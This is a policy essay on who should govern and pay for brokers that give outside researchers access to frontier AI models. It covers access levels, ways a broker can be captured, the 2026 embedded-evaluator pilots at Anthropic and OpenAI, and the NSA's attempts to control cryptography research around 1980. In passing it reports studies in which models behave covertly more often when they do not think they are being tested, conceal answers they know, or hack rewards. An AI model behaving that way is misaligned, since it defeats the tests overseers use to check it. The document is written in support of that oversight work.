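# Who should control and pay for the institutions that give researchers access to AI models

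## What an access intermediary does and where its power lies

A handful of companies build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, called frontier models, and mostly run them on their own servers. Outsiders use these models through a chat window or an API, which lets a program send text to the model and receive its replies. That is enough for plenty of research, such as counting how often a chatbot gets voting dates wrong. Researchers who want to know whether a model hides things from its testers usually need more access, and at present the company that owns the model tends to decide whether to grant it.

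An access intermediary, or broker, stands between the developers of frontier models and outside researchers. It decides which researchers get access to which models and on what terms, or carries out those decisions. Brokers are appealing because few people would let a company choose its own examiners. But a broker takes over much of the power that the developer had, and somebody has to govern it and pay its bills. Developers, security agencies and governments all have reasons to want a say in what it does, so anyone designing a broker has to keep each of them from gaining too much influence.

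### What a chat window leaves out

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort access to a model into three levels by depth. With black-box access, a researcher sends prompts and reads the responses. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word, and lets the researcher train the model further on her own data. White-box access covers the rest, most importantly the ability to read and change all the activations, which are the numbers a model computes between prompt and answer.

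Some useful kinds of access don't require seeing a model's internals. Researchers could study checkpoints, which are copies of the model the developer saved at various points in training, or a "helpful-only" model, a version without the training that makes the public one refuse dangerous requests. They could also study usage records, which would show what people do with a model. In *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) looked at six developers and found that none shared any information about usage trends.

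Tests for deception best show why the depth of access matters, because models now often recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment that the firm, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, ran with OpenAI on the model o3. When the researchers cut the passages in which o3 reasoned that it might be under evaluation, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The experiment required rewriting the model's reasoning partway through, which nobody can do from a chat window. Apollo has an obvious interest in deeper access for firms like itself, but the experiment would require that access whoever ran it.

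There is also direct evidence that a model's outputs can become less informative. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) tested whether detectors could distinguish honest replies from those in which a small model, Gemma-2-9b, had been prompted to conceal answers it knew. As the model gave its false answers more confidently, the score of a detector that used only the outputs fell from 0.99 to 0.68, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A detector that read the model's activations stayed near 0.95. This result covers only one small model and one kind of prompt. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reviews a wider set of comparisons and describes the results as mixed. Methods that read internals did as well as output-only monitors or better on many tasks, but gave no measurable help to an automated agent that audits models.

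Researchers can use checkpoints to study when in training a behaviour appears. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tracked how a model's internal distinction between tests and real use developed across the training stages of Olmo 3. This was possible because the makers of Olmo 3 publish those checkpoints. Outsiders who want checkpoints of a closed model have to ask the company for them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that testing the final version shortly before release is too late for risks that arise while the company is already using the model internally.

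For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager interviewed AI researchers and found that lack of access often limits their work, but that the access they need varies greatly by field. Evaluators also need enough time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. Even the US government's testing center lacks the time and access for rigorous tests, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*.

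### Why developers hold back

Developers have real reasons to refuse access. A helpful-only model may assist with a cyberattack if asked. A study might want one for that reason, but it also makes the developer worry about who logs in. An outside researcher with access to the activations has a better chance of reconstructing, and so stealing, the model, and even next-word probabilities can reveal trade secrets such as its size and architecture. Supervising outside researchers takes staff time, and usage records contain other people's private conversations.

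*Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) points out that access rules can be too loose or too strict. Once a model is on the internet, nobody can recall it, while overly strict rules delay safety research when it would do the most good. Charnock and colleagues think precautions from other industries, such as temporary accounts, audit trails and supervised reading rooms, can probably manage the risks. But *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists outside access to models and to user logs among the field's unsolved technical problems.

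Outsiders can't check a developer's reasons for withholding access. A company could claim to be protecting trade secrets when it is really hiding something embarrassing in its checkpoints. A broker that the developer trusts with some of the details could check such a claim, and this may be the best argument for having one. The broker would also have to protect the evaluators' secrets. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, observe that evaluators need to keep their test questions private for the tests to stay valid.

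### What is and isn't a broker

Brokers allocate the access that evaluators use. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), for instance, is about evaluators, not brokers, even though the evaluators it discusses get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. An organisation that did both jobs would decide its competitors' applications for access. A regulator can impose duties on a company and punish a breach, whereas a broker has only the powers that its agreements with developers or a statute give it.

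The most common arrangement today is the developer's own research program. Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, examined ten programs that offered AI models or computing to academics in September 2026, and developers ran six of them. Some arrangements are hybrids, such as the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit with a fund for independent safety research. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) treats the Forum as a third-party intermediary. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so although it is legally separate, it isn't very independent of the companies whose models the research concerns.

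### Five powers and one application

A broker can have five powers: to admit researchers, to choose the models and the depth of access, to set the price, to review publications and to withdraw access. Each power has a proper use, but a captured broker can misuse it. A broker is captured when it exists to serve researchers or the public but comes to serve a party it depends on, which can happen without anyone at the broker taking a bribe or lying.

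Suppose four university researchers want to find out whether an unreleased model deceives its testers. They ask for the model's raw reasoning and activations, a helpful-only version, three checkpoints, six months and the freedom to publish. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar real case, in which six Apollo staff worked inside OpenAI for four months, with limits on their access and a right to explain those limits publicly.

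The broker first decides whether to admit the four applicants, checking that they are who they say they are, that their study makes sense and that their computers are secure. A captured broker could usually keep them out without rejecting them, either by announcing priority topics that leave out deception or by asking for one more document until the model is on sale. If a security agency had captured it, the broker might restrict the subject to people with security clearances. Harrington and Vermeulen found something milder in developers' own programs, where OpenAI and Cohere listed the research areas that interested them most. Harrington and Vermeulen also cite a "strong impression" among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees helped.

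Once the team is granted access, its own university may still have to approve the project, which the broker can't control. Lavinda followed one award, on which she was the principal investigator, through a US university that required review even of free AI tools. Eighteen days after her request, she had an automated ticket but no substantive reply. Six of her ten programs didn't say how long access lasted. If the team's six months start on the day of the award, paperwork will use up some of that time.

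The broker then chooses the model and the depth of access. This is probably where a captured broker could do the most harm while attracting the least attention. It could approve an application but say that only black-box access to the near-final version is available, for one week. The team would run its tests, find little and publish an honest paper that the developer could quote, while concealment that only the model's activations would have shown went undetected. If the broker had refused the application, the public would at least have known that something was off limits. Developers who run their own schemes face the same complaint. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a researcher who objected that OpenAI's outside assessors had very narrow scopes and could not see its internal chat.

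The price of access helps determine who can do research. A team that has to run the same tests thousands of times needs someone to pay for the computing and for the engineer who supervises the connection. According to Harrington and Vermeulen, Anthropic's program for outside researchers gave $1,000 in credits in 2024, with no exemption from the usual rules of use. A captured intermediary could charge everyone the full cost, which sounds fair but excludes researchers without wealthy funders, or it could waive the fee for projects its backers like.

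The team's draft reports that the model concealed what it was doing in one run out of twelve, and it includes the prompts that triggered this. Prepublication review, the right to read findings before publication and sometimes to cut them, has a legitimate purpose here because the prompts might help someone misuse the model. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would permit only time-limited redactions, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety. Even that list is broad, and a captured broker could redact the one-in-twelve figure on "security" grounds or hold the draft until the developer has retired the model.

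The broker's last power is to withdraw access. If a team member leaks the helpful-only model, the broker has to cut the team off the same day. But it can also cut off a team whose early results are unwelcome. Harrington and Vermeulen report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts of people doing public interest research. This power can influence research even if the broker never uses it, because a team that hopes to return next year knows what would annoy its hosts. When the company being studied decides how much freedom researchers have and can take it away, they have only independence by permission, and a weak broker would pass that condition on to everyone it admits.

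### The four channels of capture

Funding is the most obvious source of influence over a broker, because a broker will listen to anyone who can cut its next budget. The AI Evaluator Forum letter recommends that evaluators refuse any payment that depends on their findings and have funding they can trust to continue after an unflattering report. A broker needs such secure funding at least as much, because all of its researchers depend on the broker.

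Information is a less visible source of power. The broker relies on the developer to tell it which checkpoints exist. If the developer says that activations can't be exported safely, the broker needs its own engineers to check that claim. Harrington and Vermeulen warn that a company might give researchers a slightly different model from the one the public uses, and a broker without technical staff would not find out.

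Developers can influence an intermediary through its staff, because few people can judge an application like the team's and developers hire from the same small pool. A reviewer who may later want a job at the company may favor it without being told to. The letter calls on evaluators to disclose and reduce conflicts of interest, but it has no specific rule for people who move between jobs at evaluators and developers.

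The threat of exclusion looks the hardest of the four to prevent by design. A broker with a secure budget and incorruptible staff can still have nothing to offer researchers if a developer stops supplying models. Harrington and Vermeulen write that by 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had released new models without first giving Britain's AI Safety Institute access, even though it is a publicly funded government body. They conclude that the law may have to compel developers to open their models to outsiders.

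### Paying, appointing and deciding

Three different parties can pay for an access intermediary, appoint its board, and decide on each application, but people often treat these roles as one when they argue about its independence.

The three main sources of money are legislatures, developers and philanthropists. An appropriation is public money that a legislature votes for a stated purpose and period, and the next legislature can vote for less. Charges on developers, whether a levy that all of them owe by law or a fee for a particular service, make the broker's income depend on the industry it is supposed to stay independent of. Philanthropists can provide money quickly, but they can also lose interest quickly.

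An intermediary's funders don't necessarily choose its board. A government could cover all the costs and let universities appoint the members, or a developer could hold three seats without paying anything. The research team in our example would probably never meet the board, but the board sets the rules on depth of access, price and publication, and can dismiss the director who applies them.

The board may not decide on applications either. In the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a US scheme that shares out computing and model credits, researchers apply to the National Science Foundation, a public agency. Anthropic donated credits for ten researchers. According to Harrington and Vermeulen, the donation was for projects related to climate change, and evaluations of Anthropic's own model, Claude, were out of scope. The team could not have used those credits to study deception in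 Claude, even if the agency had liked the idea. Harrington and Vermeulen also describe a proposal from Stanford researchers for a review board that would represent academia, industry, civil society and affected groups. The board would recommend which applications to accept, and the developer would then approve, defer or reject them.

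## Developers that choose and pay their own evaluators: Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices. Each company picked its evaluators and negotiated terms with them without a broker, and Anthropic said it would pay for some of the work. The companies therefore hold all five powers that a broker would otherwise have. These arrangements are a useful baseline because, if evaluators can do honest and informative work on such terms, a new institution may not be worth creating.

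Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the first pledge in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", committing the company to embedded evaluators with access like an employee's. On 12 September Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same, as Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also called for embedding outside organisations. The phrase "employee-like access" left the companies a lot of discretion over what evaluators could see, because some employees of an AI company may be able to open the training logs of every model while others see little beyond their own team's work.

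### Anthropic hires a customer

On 18 September, Anthropic announced that it had chosen Accenture, a consulting company that helps businesses and governments adopt AI, as its first embedded evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find their weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. The evaluators are supposed to work inside Anthropic, observing models during training, following decisions about building and releasing them, and checking whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

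Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. That averages at least $200 million a year, a very large sum for a field that has been funded mostly by grants. The $1 billion is a forecast of spending on capacity, not Accenture's fee.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company will fund the work directly, though it said in the same announcement that the money should come from pooled or government sources, which don't exist yet. Under a pooled system, several developers would contribute to a fund and a neutral body would pay the evaluators, an arrangement that other industries have tried. Anthropic has a practical reason to go ahead, since waiting for rivals or Congress to set up a fund could take years. But a company that has spent heavily on its own arrangement has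 less reason to push for a different one.

Anthropic and Accenture have other business together. Stanciuc notes that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's announcement of the wider partnership described a joint business group built around its Claude models, with training for about 30,000 Accenture staff and Claude Code for tens of thousands of Accenture's developers.

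As a big customer, Accenture has some reason to want the truth about Claude, because it would be among the first to suffer if Claude quietly sabotaged code. But Accenture also makes money by helping other companies adopt Claude, and a public report that the newest model deceives its users would hurt that business. Accenture probably has more reason to oppose publication than to support it, because it could protect itself by acting on a private warning.

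### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic's next choice was easier to defend. On 15 October it announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and had spent the past year reviewing Anthropic's reports on its models' risks. Six METR employees received company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and had begun talks with Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models.

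Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious users and some, such as details of training and computing, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can study the secret material and give the public their evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic wants these evaluators to have expertise and to be independent, which it takes to mean that they hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. METR fits that description better than Accenture, although a firm of Accenture's size could plausibly say that it doesn't depend on any one supplier.

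Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but it kept the power to remove the evidence for them. Boero (2026) reported the lack of a veto in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, under a headline that said the company could not silence the six evaluators, which is true of their conclusions. Three weeks later, METR published an assessment that showed how much the power to remove evidence matters.

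METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, though METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and tell readers whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster.

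That explanation is believable, since evidence of how an AI company uses AI to do research is bound to include some of its most valuable techniques. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR reports that both its researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain about it. Publishing evidence is most useful when it is this ambiguous, because other researchers might weigh it differently. Without it, readers of the assessment have to trust METR's judgment. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes, and outsiders can hardly repeat an assessment when most of the best evidence is missing.

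METR's right to announce the redactions was still useful. It let METR publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what the report leaves out. Without that right, the report would have looked like a complete account based on rather thin evidence.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed its agreements two months after Altman's pledge. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, introduces Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. Depending on what each assessment needs, they get access to some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the people responsible for the work. Outsiders had previously been unable to get several of these for closed models.

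Apollo's team of six will spend four months testing four claims, which Mowshowitz quotes from OpenAI's announcement:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind any such attempt would be detectable.

The pilot resembles a design that Apollo Research proposed in September. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that evaluators should try to verify or falsify specific safety claims made by developers. A developer would find it harder to dismiss a falsified claim than a general expression of concern. But whoever words the claims decides what the evaluators can refute. One clear counterexample would refute "Models have not attempted subversion during internal use", while a claim about what "strong" tests bring out leaves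 more room for argument about which tests were strong.

Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, even when that information is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

The rule about employees is more unusual. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was down for two weeks in August, Apollo would need to find the gap in the logs or get the company to confirm it. The rule protects OpenAI from hearsay, since the engineer may have been wrong. But candid conversation is one of the main reasons to put evaluators inside a company,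 and the rule lets OpenAI prevent Apollo from publishing some of what they hear. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions, so readers would learn that something was missing but probably not what it was.

METR's first assignment is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards. OpenAI selected the run, but METR sets its own priorities within it and can sample checkpoints, monitoring alerts and records of the model's attempts. The two also have a preliminary agreement for another test of OpenAI's monitoring systems.

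Goodfire is an odd member of the group. It will analyse the internals of models to help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its assessments are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is to Goodfire's credit, but a company that OpenAI has considered buying is an awkward choice for an independent assessor. It makes more sense to count Goodfire as a supplier of safety research.

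#### Transluce's terms

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published the fullest terms. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December 2026, to examine OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (when a model earns its reward by a trick instead of doing the task). Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can also read selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and documents in which OpenAI argues that its systems are safe.

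OpenAI must approve each member of the Transluce team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It also decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing and supplies devices and workspace. OpenAI sees the report before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information.

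Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The four researchers in the earlier example, who wanted to know whether an unreleased model deceives its testers, could do much of their study under these terms but couldn't publish any of it. This restriction matters because much of the case for embedding concerns risks that arise before release. A company might use a deceptive model to write its code for months while the evaluators who discovered the deception couldn't tell the public.

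The complete report goes to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to the same committee, and it will report publicly what access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed. These protections are real, and some of them constrain OpenAI. An executive who wants to refuse a request for checkpoints has to consider how the refusal will look when it is reported in January.

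But Transluce also has a weaker incentive to avoid a quarrel with OpenAI. The two intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details. Six weeks from early December ends in mid-January, so Transluce may well be finishing its first report while it negotiates access for the second. Nothing suggests that Transluce will soften its findings.

#### A first step or a broken promise

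OpenAI defends these limits partly by arguing that access should fit the task. A team that studies one training run doesn't obviously need the company's whole chat history, and every extra login adds some risk of a leak. OpenAI had also published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one of the principles is time to fix findings before publication. Computer security researchers commonly give companies such a period, and it is justified when assessors find a new hole in a monitoring system. A fixed number of days would work better than an open-ended delay, which a company could keep extending by finding more things to fix.

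OpenAI also presents the pilots as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary promises that AI companies signed in September. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but points out that OpenAI doesn't mention Altman's earlier, much stronger pledge. NPR contrasted Altman's promise of "employee level" access with a much more restrictive program, and Transluce states that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. According to Mowshowitz, former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. He is glad that the pilots are happening with credible partners when nobody forced OpenAI to act, and he hopes they will lead to something better. The agreements for 2027 should show whether they do.

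### The evaluators' own conditions

On the day Anthropic announced the Accenture deal, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of research organisations, published its open letter with five minimum conditions for embedding evaluators: independence, a range of evaluators, transparency, protection from retaliation and depth of access. Several signatories had an interest in the outcome because they work for organisations that stood to be embedded, including METR, Transluce and SecureBio. Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and many academics also signed.

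On independence, the signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum letter say that developers should not own or govern their evaluators or have other significant business with them. Accenture plainly fails the last condition. METR and Transluce seem to meet it, but it is doubtful whether Goodfire does.

Both developers do well on the variety of their evaluators. The letter's signatories want several evaluating organisations with different expertise, all free to reveal where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff. Anthropic has at least three evaluators and OpenAI has four. But OpenAI's first assessments all concern alignment and safeguards, and the signatories want assessments to cover a range of risks, as well as incidents that have caused real harm.

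The results on the transparency condition are more mixed. Transluce can communicate directly with a board committee and publish the terms, as the signatories asked. But the signatories would allow redactions only for a short list of reasons and through a process with a time limit. Anthropic's right to redact any non-public information is broader than that list, although its cuts to METR's assessment might qualify as protecting intellectual property. OpenAI's ban on results about internal-only models is broader still, because it excludes a whole category of findings before anyone has looked at them.

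The signatories also want protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that would continue after an unflattering report. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, so Accenture has little assurance that its funding would continue. Transluce receives no fee from OpenAI, but it could lose its access, and the terms it lists don't oblige OpenAI to invite it back. Dropping a well-known evaluator would hurt a developer's reputation somewhat, which protects METR more than it would protect an obscure university team.

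The last condition is access equal to that of highly privileged employees, including candid private conversations with staff. METR's position at Anthropic comes closest. OpenAI's pilots fall short, according to the evaluators themselves. Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the letter in September, and by November his organisation had accepted much less access than the letter demands. Transluce was open about the gap and probably had to choose between this access and none, so accepting it wasn't hypocritical. But it shows how little bargaining power evaluators have when the developer controls access.

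The signatories point to the AEF-1 standard as one way to write down such conditions. METR and SecureBio were among its early users, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions under which it worked at OpenAI. A common standard makes it easier to compare agreements and notice what a developer refused. But it binds only those who agree to it, and the signatories want someone to codify and enforce such conditions.

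GovAI also recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The six-week and four-month pilots fall far short of this, and a developer's practices can change the week after an evaluation ends.

### Donors as the other payer

If developers shouldn't pay evaluators, philanthropists are the most obvious alternative, and they already fund much of this work. METR began as a project of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and became independent in 2023. In 2024 it won support through the Audacious Project, a TED program that gathers large gifts from several donors. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months for work that includes assessing risks, testing monitoring systems and investigating incidents. That is a lot for a nonprofit of its kind, but about a third of what Anthropic expects to invest in embedded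 evaluation in an average year.

Most evaluators have had a harder time raising money. Apollo Research's *18 Month Update* (2024) reported that the organisation was still seeking long-term commitments of at least a million dollars a year and that fundraising took up much of its leaders' time. Developers were already interested in its work, and by then it was working with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Donors can also leave a project midway, as foundations did with Social Science One, an attempt to give academics Facebook data. An evaluator that has just published an unwelcome report could lose its access and its grants in the same year for unrelated reasons.

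Developers have also tried paying through a shared fund, the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund. At first an outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran it independently. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* treats this as a precedent for a larger fund, partly because an outside operator eases antitrust worries about competitors pooling their money. The plan would also require clear criteria for assessors, such as a record of finding weaknesses in models and good internal security, and a list of approved methods that could be updated as the technology changes.

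An outside operator can stop a contributor from rewarding a friendly researcher, but it can't make contributors pay again next year, and contributors who set up the arrangement may also be able to change it. A grant also doesn't give researchers access to a developer's systems. If the AI Safety Fund paid for a study of deception, the researchers would still have to ask the developer for the checkpoints.

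#### Are the donors independent?

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that donor money doesn't make evaluators independent, because donors and developers have ties to each other. In his account, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluating organisations, and staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. He examines the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve member organisations and writes that many of them grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that directs donations to the causes its members judge most valuable and that has put a great deal into reducing risks from AI.

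Bak-Coleman names Page Hedley and Rajiv Dattani, who both signed the letter that demands meaningful independence. Hedley runs the member organisation Guidelight. He previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, directed an AI program at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy and worked at a Georgetown research center that had effective altruist funding. Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was also a founding adviser at Transluce. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell, the evaluators were called "Cleaner Futures" and a charity between them was called "Carboniferous Giving".

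The comparison is effective, but it leaves out what the donors want. Few people would suspect an oil company's charity of exaggerating the dangers of oil, but donors to AI safety are often very worried about AI, and one who owns shares in Anthropic might welcome a harsh report even if it cost him money. The bias could therefore be towards exaggerating some dangers, or towards studying the dangers that interest these donors and neglecting others. Bak-Coleman, who dismisses claims that AI will destroy humanity as the work of cranks, would presumably object to that bias at least as strongly.

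He also doesn't show that the connections have changed any finding, and there is some evidence that they haven't. In March 2026 METR reported that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, with a similar result. These findings were public and somewhat embarrassing, but a sensible company is glad to receive them because it can fix the vulnerabilities. Nobody has yet seen what an embedded evaluator does with a result that would prevent a major release.

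Evaluators have tried to manage conflicts of interest with rules. Transluce, for example, has refused payment from OpenAI, and OpenAI's protocols for the pilots include disclosures of conflicts and cooling-off periods. METR's policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, has staff write down the full details of any potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have materially less trust in the assessment. This is a good test, but it works best for individuals, who can sell their shares or stay off a project. An organisation whose main donor holds a stake in the company under study can't ask its whole staff to step aside.

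Bak-Coleman anticipates the objection that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former company employees have sold their shares. He answers that his complaint is about the structure and whether the public can trust it, whatever the motives of the people involved. His point about charitable vehicles may be stronger than he makes it. If a foundation's endowment consists of shares in a developer, the donor no longer gains personally from the company's success, but the evaluator's future grants still depend on it.

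Still, he doesn't suggest who should pay instead, and nearly everyone who understands frontier models well enough to evaluate them has worked for, or taken money from, someone in this small field. Having several unrelated donors and publishing each donor's holdings in AI companies would help, but neither would change who controls the models. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI must still approve every person who gets access through it.

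## Security agencies as gatekeepers: cryptography in 1980 and AI models in 2026

Developers decide who may study their AI models, but during 2026 the US government also began to influence who could use the strongest ones. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, was closely involved. The NSA had also tried to control academic research around 1980, when university mathematicians were inventing powerful codes. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a public agency that funded some of those mathematicians, was then in much the same position as a broker would be today, because it had to serve researchers while a security agency warned it about them.

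### The Adleman grant

The NSA worried that published research on cryptography, the mathematics of codes, would lead foreign governments to replace weak codes that it could read, or help them break American codes. In *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, Pierce (1984) adds an unspoken worry that private inventors might produce codes even the NSA couldn't break. Banks and their customers wanted such codes, so the agency's interests differed from the public's.

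According to Pierce, the NSA claimed in 1975 that it alone could fund cryptography research and tried to stop the NSF's grants. The NSF's lawyers found no basis for the claim. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes the compromise that followed in 1977. The NSF would send cryptography proposals to the NSA for comment, but it would not accept an unexplained recommendation against funding, and it could fund the work even if the NSA objected.

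In the summer of 1980 the NSA objected to proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the three inventors of the RSA encryption method. Admiral Bobby Inman, the agency's director, wrote to the NSF that open publication of the likely results would seriously harm national security. He proposed that both men contact the NSA about funding instead. *The New York Times* ran the story on its front page under the headline "Science Agency Blocks Funds to Aid Research on Computer Coding," which Landau quotes in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*.

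In the end the NSF itself paid for the research. It approved Adleman's grant in December 1980, on the condition that he report any result that might need classifying and hold back publication during a review of up to 60 days. MIT, where Rivest worked, objected that this wording conflicted with its policy on cryptographic research. MIT already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. MIT and the NSF negotiated a different clause, and Rivest received his grant in September 1981, more than a year after Inman's letter.

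Pierce concludes that the NSA had gained control of the NSF's cryptography funding, which is hard to reconcile with two grants that the NSF made despite the NSA's objections. But he also mentions a scientist who turned down an NSF grant for fear of NSA control, a kind of loss that a count of refused proposals would miss.

### Voluntary review

Academics had other reasons to distrust the agency. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing from his home address, warned an engineering society that papers at its coming symposium might violate arms export law. Inman denied that the agency was behind the letter, and a Senate committee found that the employee had acted on his own. The symposium went ahead, but faculty advisers presented some graduate students' papers so that their universities would stand behind them. The next year the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee,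 to keep his encryption device secret or risk two years in prison. The office gave no reasons, mentioned no way to appeal, and withdrew the order after protests.

At Inman's request, the American Council on Education set up the NSF-funded Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 to find a compromise. Its nine members included university administrators, the NSA's general counsel, and mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by professional societies. They rejected a compulsory system in which every cryptography paper would go to the NSA, partly because they felt unable to judge how much secrecy was necessary, though they had not sought the security clearances that might have let them find out.

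In 1981 the group recommended a voluntary trial of review before publication. The NSA would choose which research areas to cover after consulting the technical societies. It would invite authors in those areas to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to journals. It would promptly return each manuscript with any proposed cuts, changes or delays, explaining them "to the extent feasible". An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and journals that took part could still ignore the NSA's advice.

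Davida was the only member to dissent. He thought basic research would be difficult to separate from knowledge that applied directly to real code systems. He also feared that a voluntary system would be a step towards a compulsory one, and that the NSA would use the group's report to argue for government controls.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers. It raised security concerns about two, and Wallerstein reports that everyone involved was satisfied with how these were resolved. Pierce, by contrast, writes that researchers had "all but officially ignored" the review scheme. He took that phrase from a 1982 book, so it is no more recent than Wallerstein's count. Forty-six papers is a lot for a field that produced fewer than 100 a year. Pierce's account is probably better evidence that researchers resented the scheme than that they stayed away from it.

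The NSA wasn't satisfied either. Because it received papers at the same time as the journals, it feared that a "blockbuster" result might get into print before anyone could stop it. According to Pierce, the agency threatened to enforce more restrictive laws. But the Justice Department had concluded in a 1978 memorandum that it was unconstitutional to use the arms export rules to stop scientists from disclosing their own cryptographic ideas. The memorandum wasn't binding, but it must have made a voluntary arrangement more attractive to the agency.

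AI researchers today have much less protection than Adleman had. He needed money and paper to do his work, and once he had a result, the government had to find a lawful way to stop him from publishing it. A researcher studying a closed AI model also needs access to the model. If the government can block that access, it can stop her work before she has any findings to publish, and the constitutional protection for publishing doesn't help her much.

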